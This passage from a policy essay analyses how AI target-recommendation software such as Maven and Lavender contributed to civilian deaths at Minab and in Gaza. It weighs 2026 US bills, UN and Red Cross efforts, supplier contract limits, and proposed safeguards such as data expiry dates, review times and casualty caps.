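| Orders on review times and thresholds, and who issued them | What the general chose and knew |
| Video from before and after the strike | What was visible, and who died |

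The army would have to preserve the software as it was on the day of the strike. Scharf and Bazzy warn that if a system has changed since then, experts may be unable to reconstruct how it worked. With a saved copy and the original data, they could rerun the recommendation and test whether a newer photograph would have changed it. This may be enough to decide whether the colonel should have asked for a newer photograph, though it would not fully explain the model's reasoning.

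Bo suggests that blockchain-based records could help. Each entry carries a code calculated from the one before it, so a later change to an old entry can be detected. The method cannot correct an entry that was false from the start. The other records are also limited, because an officer can leave a file open for half an hour without reading it, and an officer's name on the approval, which some bills would require, does not show what that person knew.

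Good logs would also protect careful officers. If the colonel had asked for new video and the general's staff had refused, the logs would show this, and the blame would shift to the people who refused.

Someone outside the unit that orders a strike should keep a copy of the strike records. After a US strike at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, an analyst wrote in a secure chat, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." The ground unit that had ordered the attack also assessed the civilian deaths, and the public did not learn of the strike for another two years.

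## Proposed limits on commanders and on the software

Trials and discipline come after people have died, but other proposals would change how an army chooses its targets. Under the error model, a limit saves lives if it lowers the number of nominations (N), the share that are wrong (e) or the bystanders killed per strike (k), or if it raises the share of wrong entries that reviewers catch (r). Several well-known proposals would have changed none of these in Gaza or at Minab, mostly because their sponsors wrote them for weapons that choose their own targets.

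### The bills in the US Congress

Between March and June 2026, US senators introduced six bills on military AI. They differ most in whether they cover software like Maven, which recommends targets but leaves the attack to people.

Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* lists "target recommendation for lethal operations" as a high-consequence use. Before troops could use such software, an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing.

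The design rules in Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* apply to AI that generates, ranks or recommends targets only when it is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. They would probably not cover a target list that software prints for pilots. The bill also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons. But it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", the same wording that leaves Maven largely outside Directive 3000.09. A lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't apply because Maven is neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous. Even if the bill did cover Maven, its higher risk level for AI depends on private data and damage to the Pentagon's mission.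 A program that often listed civilians as targets could arguably stay in the lower level if the missions succeeded.

Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* and Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* focus on autonomous weapons. Kelly also joined Tom Cotton, a Republican, on the WARP Act, which requires a study of how AI affects soldiers' skills.

| Sponsors | Main clause that bears on targeting |
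|---|---|
| Gillibrand | Logs, a record of known faults, and a procedure for sending uncertain outputs to further human review |
| Schiff | One accountable commander for each attack or class of attacks, and records of how the system selected the target |
| Coons and Reed | Monitoring for changes in data that could cause the software to fail |
| Slotkin | No waiver for an autonomous weapon that makes more errors than trained people |
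| Kelly | Records of targeting decisions, and a permanent civilian-harm office |
| Kelly and Cotton | A study of where AI makes people better or worse at their jobs |

In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House bill on AI-generated targets. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require commanders to verify these targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, with an exemption for missile defence.

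The annual defence bill offered the best chance of turning any of this into law. The Senate committee's draft largely followed Coons and Reed's proposal and included substantial parts of Kelly's bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft requires that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record how it selected targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

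The House version would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation" (weaponeering means matching a weapon to a target). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". The extension would bring Maven and any American equivalent of Lavender under the directive. But the Pentagon would write the new standards itself, and could again settle for a phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

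The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8 but did not explain in its announcement what had happened to the AI sections. The bill authorises $1.141 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). It also provides for a demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem", which could help commands connect their records.

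The two drafts would not have limited the pace of operations, even in their strongest clauses. Just Security compared the proposals in July and found that none addressed the speed and scale of AI-enabled operations, or the risks that AI adds while staff are still developing a target.

### Keeping the target list current

An expiry date would lower e by removing entries that nobody has checked recently. A strict version would lock an old entry until an analyst had compared it with a new image or report. This would probably have saved the school at Minab. A date that only produced a warning might not have, because commanders reportedly bypassed existing warnings. A date that staff could extend with a click would not have saved it either, because staff had already revalidated the site several times.

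The work is manageable. Suppose a command keeps 13,000 entries, equal to the number of targets US forces struck in the first month in Iran, and each check takes half an hour. With a 90-day limit, analysts would check about 144 entries a day, which would take nine people working eight-hour shifts. A one-year limit would require just over two people. A command could use the short limit for buildings in towns and the long one for remote radar sites.

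Information about a person's location goes out of date within hours. In one Gaza case, the air force bombed a house seven hours after the target was known to be there. A one-hour limit on the age of that information would have forced someone to check again, which might have saved the two families inside. It would not have changed the larger decision to bomb junior fighters at home.

Linked databases would have let whoever opened the Minab file see the analyst's 2019 note. But links can spread mistakes as easily as corrections. If four databases copy one false report about rockets, an officer may think that four sources agree. Each copy should therefore show where and when the claim originated.

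Two of the Senate bills address data quality more generally. Schiff's bill would require a system to tell operators in near-real time whether its data were good enough. Coons and Reed's bill would require monitoring for changed inputs. If either clause had applied to Maven, it could have prompted someone to ask what was missing from the map at Central Command.

The easiest safeguard to add is a check against protected-site data. Software can compare a strike's coordinates with the no-strike list in well under a second and block the order if they match. At Kunduz, staff had the hospital's coordinates for a minute before the gunship fired but did not notice that they matched the list. For Minab, the check would also have had to include public business listings, because it is unclear whether the school was on the military's own list. The check would have helped less in Gaza, because officers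 generally knew they were bombing homes.

### Time, sources and names

In theory, a minimum review time and a cap on approvals per reviewer have nearly the same effect. If each target takes at least ten minutes, one officer can approve at most 48 in an eight-hour shift. The cap is easier to audit, because an inspector can count approvals but cannot tell whether an officer read the file on the screen. But with only a cap, an officer can rush through all 48 in the first few hours, so a commander would do better to set both.

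The Israeli army struck 430 targets a day in the first five weeks. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken nine reviewers a day, plus more for the targets they rejected. The army's target centre had far more staff than that. Ten minutes would have given officers time to ask whether a phone still belonged to the man on the list, which might have raised r. At Minab, ten more minutes with the same old file would probably have made little difference.

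None of the Senate bills sets a minimum review time. Under Schiff's bill, tests "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and reject recommendations. Requiring that test would be a small change to the text, and commanders could use the results to set a minimum.

The House proposal for a non-AI source is more promising, because new information helps more than extra time or extra reviewers. But a non-AI source can still be useless. The Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated entry on the school was a non-AI source, and so was the target's voice when an officer in Gaza listened to it and confirmed that the target was a man. The rule would work much better if the source had to be recent, independent of the data that the software used, and relevant to whether the target was a fighter or a military building.

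With those conditions, the rule would have restored a check in Gaza, where some soldiers attacked people without corroboration, and it would have required someone to look at new images of Minab. It would also have slowed both campaigns, lowering N.

Naming a responsible officer is a weaker measure. Schiff's bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. In a large campaign, the same general could be the designated commander for thousands of attacks without having seen any of the target files. Naming the general would help investigators trace responsibility for the rules, and fear of blame might lead the general to set better ones, but it would not alone make anyone examine a particular target. Senior commanders reportedly approved the Minab strike, so the problem there was not the lack of a named senior officer.

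Gillibrand's bill requires procedures for sending uncertain outputs to further human review. This could raise r if the software reports its uncertainty accurately, but the review would not be triggered if the software confidently described a warehouse as holding rockets that had since been moved. A better trigger would include facts that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as an old image, a single source or a building large enough to hold a hundred people. The more senior reviewer should also have to obtain new information before approving the target.

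### Limits on bystander deaths

In Gaza, a low limit on bystander deaths would have saved far more lives than any clause in the Senate bills. In the earlier example of 1,000 strikes on homes with no review, 10,100 civilians die. If reviewers caught 80 percent of the wrong names, 9,220 would still die. If a limit instead kept bystander deaths to an average of one per strike, the total would fall to 1,100.

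Congress has mostly worked on e and r, and the clauses that Just Security compares include no such limit. They also include no systematic requirement to assess likely civilian harm before the military starts using a new AI system. The limit may be missing because lawmakers think of the danger as machines making mistakes. A number may also be politically awkward, since a senator who proposes a limit of five can appear to accept five deaths.

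An inaccurate forecast weakens any limit that depends on it. One remedy would be to require officers to assume that every resident is at home unless someone has seen otherwise. In the earlier Gaza example, this would raise the forecast for the block of flats from 15 to 60, and an officer who wanted to bomb the building would have to watch it first or choose another time and place.

Officers may also treat a limit on forecast deaths as permission to cause any number below it. If the limit is ten, a planner may stop looking for a safer weapon once the forecast falls to nine. The law would still require a separate judgement for each strike, so orders should make clear that staying below the limit does not make a strike lawful. A limit for the whole campaign could add a second safeguard by requiring commanders to review their rules before continuing once total forecast deaths reach it.

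None of this would have helped much at Minab, where the people who died were in the building that officers meant to hit.

### Testing the software against people

Slotkin's standard, which sounds reasonable, is that the software should make no more errors than trained people doing the same work. In the bill, it applies only when the defense secretary wants to waive the ban on using autonomous weapons to kill without appropriate human judgement and supervision. A waiver lasts up to a year, and the secretary cannot delegate the decision to grant one. If Congress extended the standard to recommendation software, three difficulties would remain.

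Software with the same error rate as human analysts can cause more harm if it nominates more targets. Suppose a team of analysts nominates 50 targets a day and gets 4 percent wrong, which is two mistakes. Software that nominates 1,000 a day with the same error rate makes 40. To make only two, it would need an error rate of 0.2 percent. A fair test would therefore compare both the error rates and the expected number of wrong strikes at the pace commanders intend to use.

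The bill also relies on the "documented error rate" of human operators, which needs to be based on the same evidence as the software's error rate. In the war against Islamic State, the US military's files recorded far less misidentification than reporters found on the ground. If the Pentagon used its own low figure for people but tested the software on old files with known answers, the software might fail even if it made fewer errors than the staff it replaced. If the Pentagon judged the software's strikes by aerial video alone, a bad program might pass.

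The last difficulty is that the waiver defines an error as a result "inconsistent with commander intent" and depends on the chance of one. If a commander in Gaza wanted more names and accepted a broad definition of a Hamas operative, a program that listed civil defence workers could be doing what he intended. The test should count civilians on the list as errors, whatever the commander asked for.

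Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, which would estimate e better than tests that look for tanks in an empty desert. The bill would also withdraw an earlier approval if the algorithm or intended targets changed substantially. That rule would suit a system like Lavender, whose users lowered the threshold and widened the target category during the war. But the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which removes most of its value for software that only recommends targets.

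Under Coons and Reed's bill, a successful review remains valid for three years and also covers "substantially similar" versions. That is a long time for models that engineers can retrain overnight, although the bill requires monitoring and further tests after changes. The Pentagon could also temporarily waive the updated legal review for software it deploys in a real conflict, when an error is most likely to kill someone.

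The Senate draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Unless Congress restores the money, the office may have too few staff to test the software well and may have to rely heavily on evidence from the companies and commands that want to use it.

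### Incident reports and pauses

Logs and incident reports can lower e and raise r for later strikes if someone acts on them, but they cannot protect the people in the first wrongly chosen building. The Senate draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the House version includes a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

The Minab strike might not qualify for either, because the map, the ranking and the weapon may all have worked as designed while an old database contained a wrong entry. Just Security notes that most of the Senate proposals focus on technical failures, and that few specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too heavily on the software. Gillibrand's bill would also require AI companies to report incidents, some within 72 hours. Its list of incidents includes stolen models and tampered data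 but not wrongful strikes, although the defense secretary could add them.

A more useful rule would cover any strike in which AI helped to choose or rank the target and civilians died unexpectedly, whether or not the software seemed at fault. It would also cover near misses. If an analyst removes a school from the target list an hour before an attack, the fault that put it there may still affect other entries.

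A stricter limit would be a mandatory pause after any strike that kills many civilians. The command would stop attacking targets that might share the same fault until staff had checked them. At Minab, analysts had evidence of US responsibility within a week. Pausing attacks on every target flagged for old intelligence could have prevented similar strikes later in the campaign, while still allowing attacks on recently confirmed launchers.

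If the command decides whether a strike was bad enough to trigger a pause, it can avoid one by delaying the investigation, but if any public allegation is enough, an enemy can invent one. An inspector outside the command could instead order a short pause on credible evidence, such as matching satellite images and missile fragments. The inspector would lift the pause once analysts had cleared the affected entries, which would give the command a reason to finish the checks quickly.

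### The United Nations and the Red Cross

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's members later asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026.

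The experts' drafts concern autonomous weapons, so a treaty based on them would not cover recommendation software such as Lavender and Maven. It could make such software more attractive, since an army could keep most of the speed of an autonomous weapon and avoid the treaty by adding a quick human approval.

In a second, more relevant UN process, the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024 and asked the secretary-general for a report focused on uses other than autonomous weapons. The resolution is not binding and sets no standard for how an officer should review a target.

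The ICRC holds that decision-support software may inform the people whom the law requires to judge a target but must not replace them, and that they need enough time to make that judgement. A minimum review time or an independent source would come close to meeting these conditions, but the ICRC cannot impose either.

The United States launched a political declaration in 2023 that covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states pledge to test military AI and to train staff about automation bias. The declaration is non-binding and specifies no error rates or review times, so a government could endorse it and still allow 20-second checks of AI-generated targets.

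A treaty with numerical limits seems unlikely while states cannot agree on the simpler question of autonomous weapons. Allies could make faster progress by agreeing on standards for the targeting software they share. For example, NATO members that use the same version of Maven could require every target nomination to list its sources and their dates.

### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can limit how an army uses their software by prohibiting certain uses in the contract. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted its agreement with the Pentagon to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. In February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and turned to a competitor, OpenAI, according to Just Security.

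Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and a developer is well placed to know its product's weaknesses. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Commanders also cannot easily plan a campaign around software that its seller may withdraw. The sponsors of the Coons and Reed bill took the company's side in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), accusing the Pentagon of trying to "blacklist and discriminate against" firms that required safeguards.

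Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation that the Pentagon had made under a separate law. Both rulings concerned only temporary relief.

Whoever wins, Anthropic's two exclusions would not have affected the strike on the school, because people approved it. They would not have affected Lavender either, which the Israeli army reportedly developed itself. A supplier's refusal also has less effect when a rival will do the work. According to the Pentagon's sworn account, xAI's Grok contributed to Maven workflows that helped US forces attack 2,000 targets in 96 hours in the Iran war.

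Suppliers could ask for contract terms that would change e or r. A contract could require the software to show the date and origin of every claim in a summary, or allow its use only for tasks on which the army had tested it. The supplier would struggle to enforce the second condition, since it usually cannot see classified operations. A law or purchasing rule would be more reliable because it would bind every supplier and would not depend on one company's willingness to lose a contract.

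### Speed, secrecy and rigidity

The most serious military objection is that reviewing each target could take too long against a strong opponent. In a war with China, a force that spent half an hour on each target could lose ships and airfields while its officers were still reviewing. Coons and Reed accept part of this argument. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a summary of their bill, they warn that China and Russia are adopting military AI at an accelerating pace, and that the United States could lose a decisive advantage if it fails to match them.

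Exemptions for missile defence cover the most urgent cases. For the rest, commanders can set review times according to the danger to civilians. If 4,000 of 5,000 daily targets were warships, radars and armour far from civilians, and officers spent two minutes on each of those instead of half an hour, the number of officers needed at any time would fall from about 104 to 26. Some targets would end up in the wrong group, so staff would need to check a sample of the quick approvals.

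Analysts can also do much of the slow work before a war by rechecking fixed sites in peacetime. A building whose entry is current on the first day of the war then needs little more than a final look. The objection is therefore a weak defence of old target files. It is stronger against requiring a fresh non-AI source for a moving launcher, so an exception for confirmed launchers would be sensible.

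Clark also points out that planning used to involve many people with different kinds of expertise, whose disagreements acted as a check. A formal review partly replaces the check that the army lost when software took over their work. Comparing the new process only with instant approval therefore exaggerates the burden the review adds.

The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to classify some limits than to set none. An enemy who knew that US forces would never risk more than five civilians could keep six beside every launcher. Congress could receive the casualty limit in a classified report, and the public could be told that a limit exists, who set it and how often commanders have exceeded it. The bills already allow some secrecy. Slotkin's bill permits a classified annex, and Gillibrand's lets the Pentagon notify Congress up to 48 hours after it first deploys a system in extraordinary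 circumstances. An enemy would gain little from learning about an expiry date on target files, since it could at most change a building's appearance and force another check.

Rigid laws can remain in force after the software they describe has changed. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improves. The House bill addresses this with a five-year period for non-AI verification, but nobody can know today that the software will deserve more trust in 2031. Coons and Reed would instead keep human oversight and a manual override until AI reaches "a reliability threshold", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). A reliability threshold is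 the better principle if someone other than the program's users measures the reliability.

A new administration can weaken a Pentagon directive within months, though relying on directives alone would avoid rigid rules. Congress could instead require each commander to set a maximum age for target data, a minimum review time, a score threshold and a casualty limit, and to sign these limits before a campaign begins. The commander could change them as the war changed, but would have to record the reason and report it to the next level of command and to Congress. Under such a rule, the officers in Gaza who lowered the threshold to get more names would have needed a general's signature.
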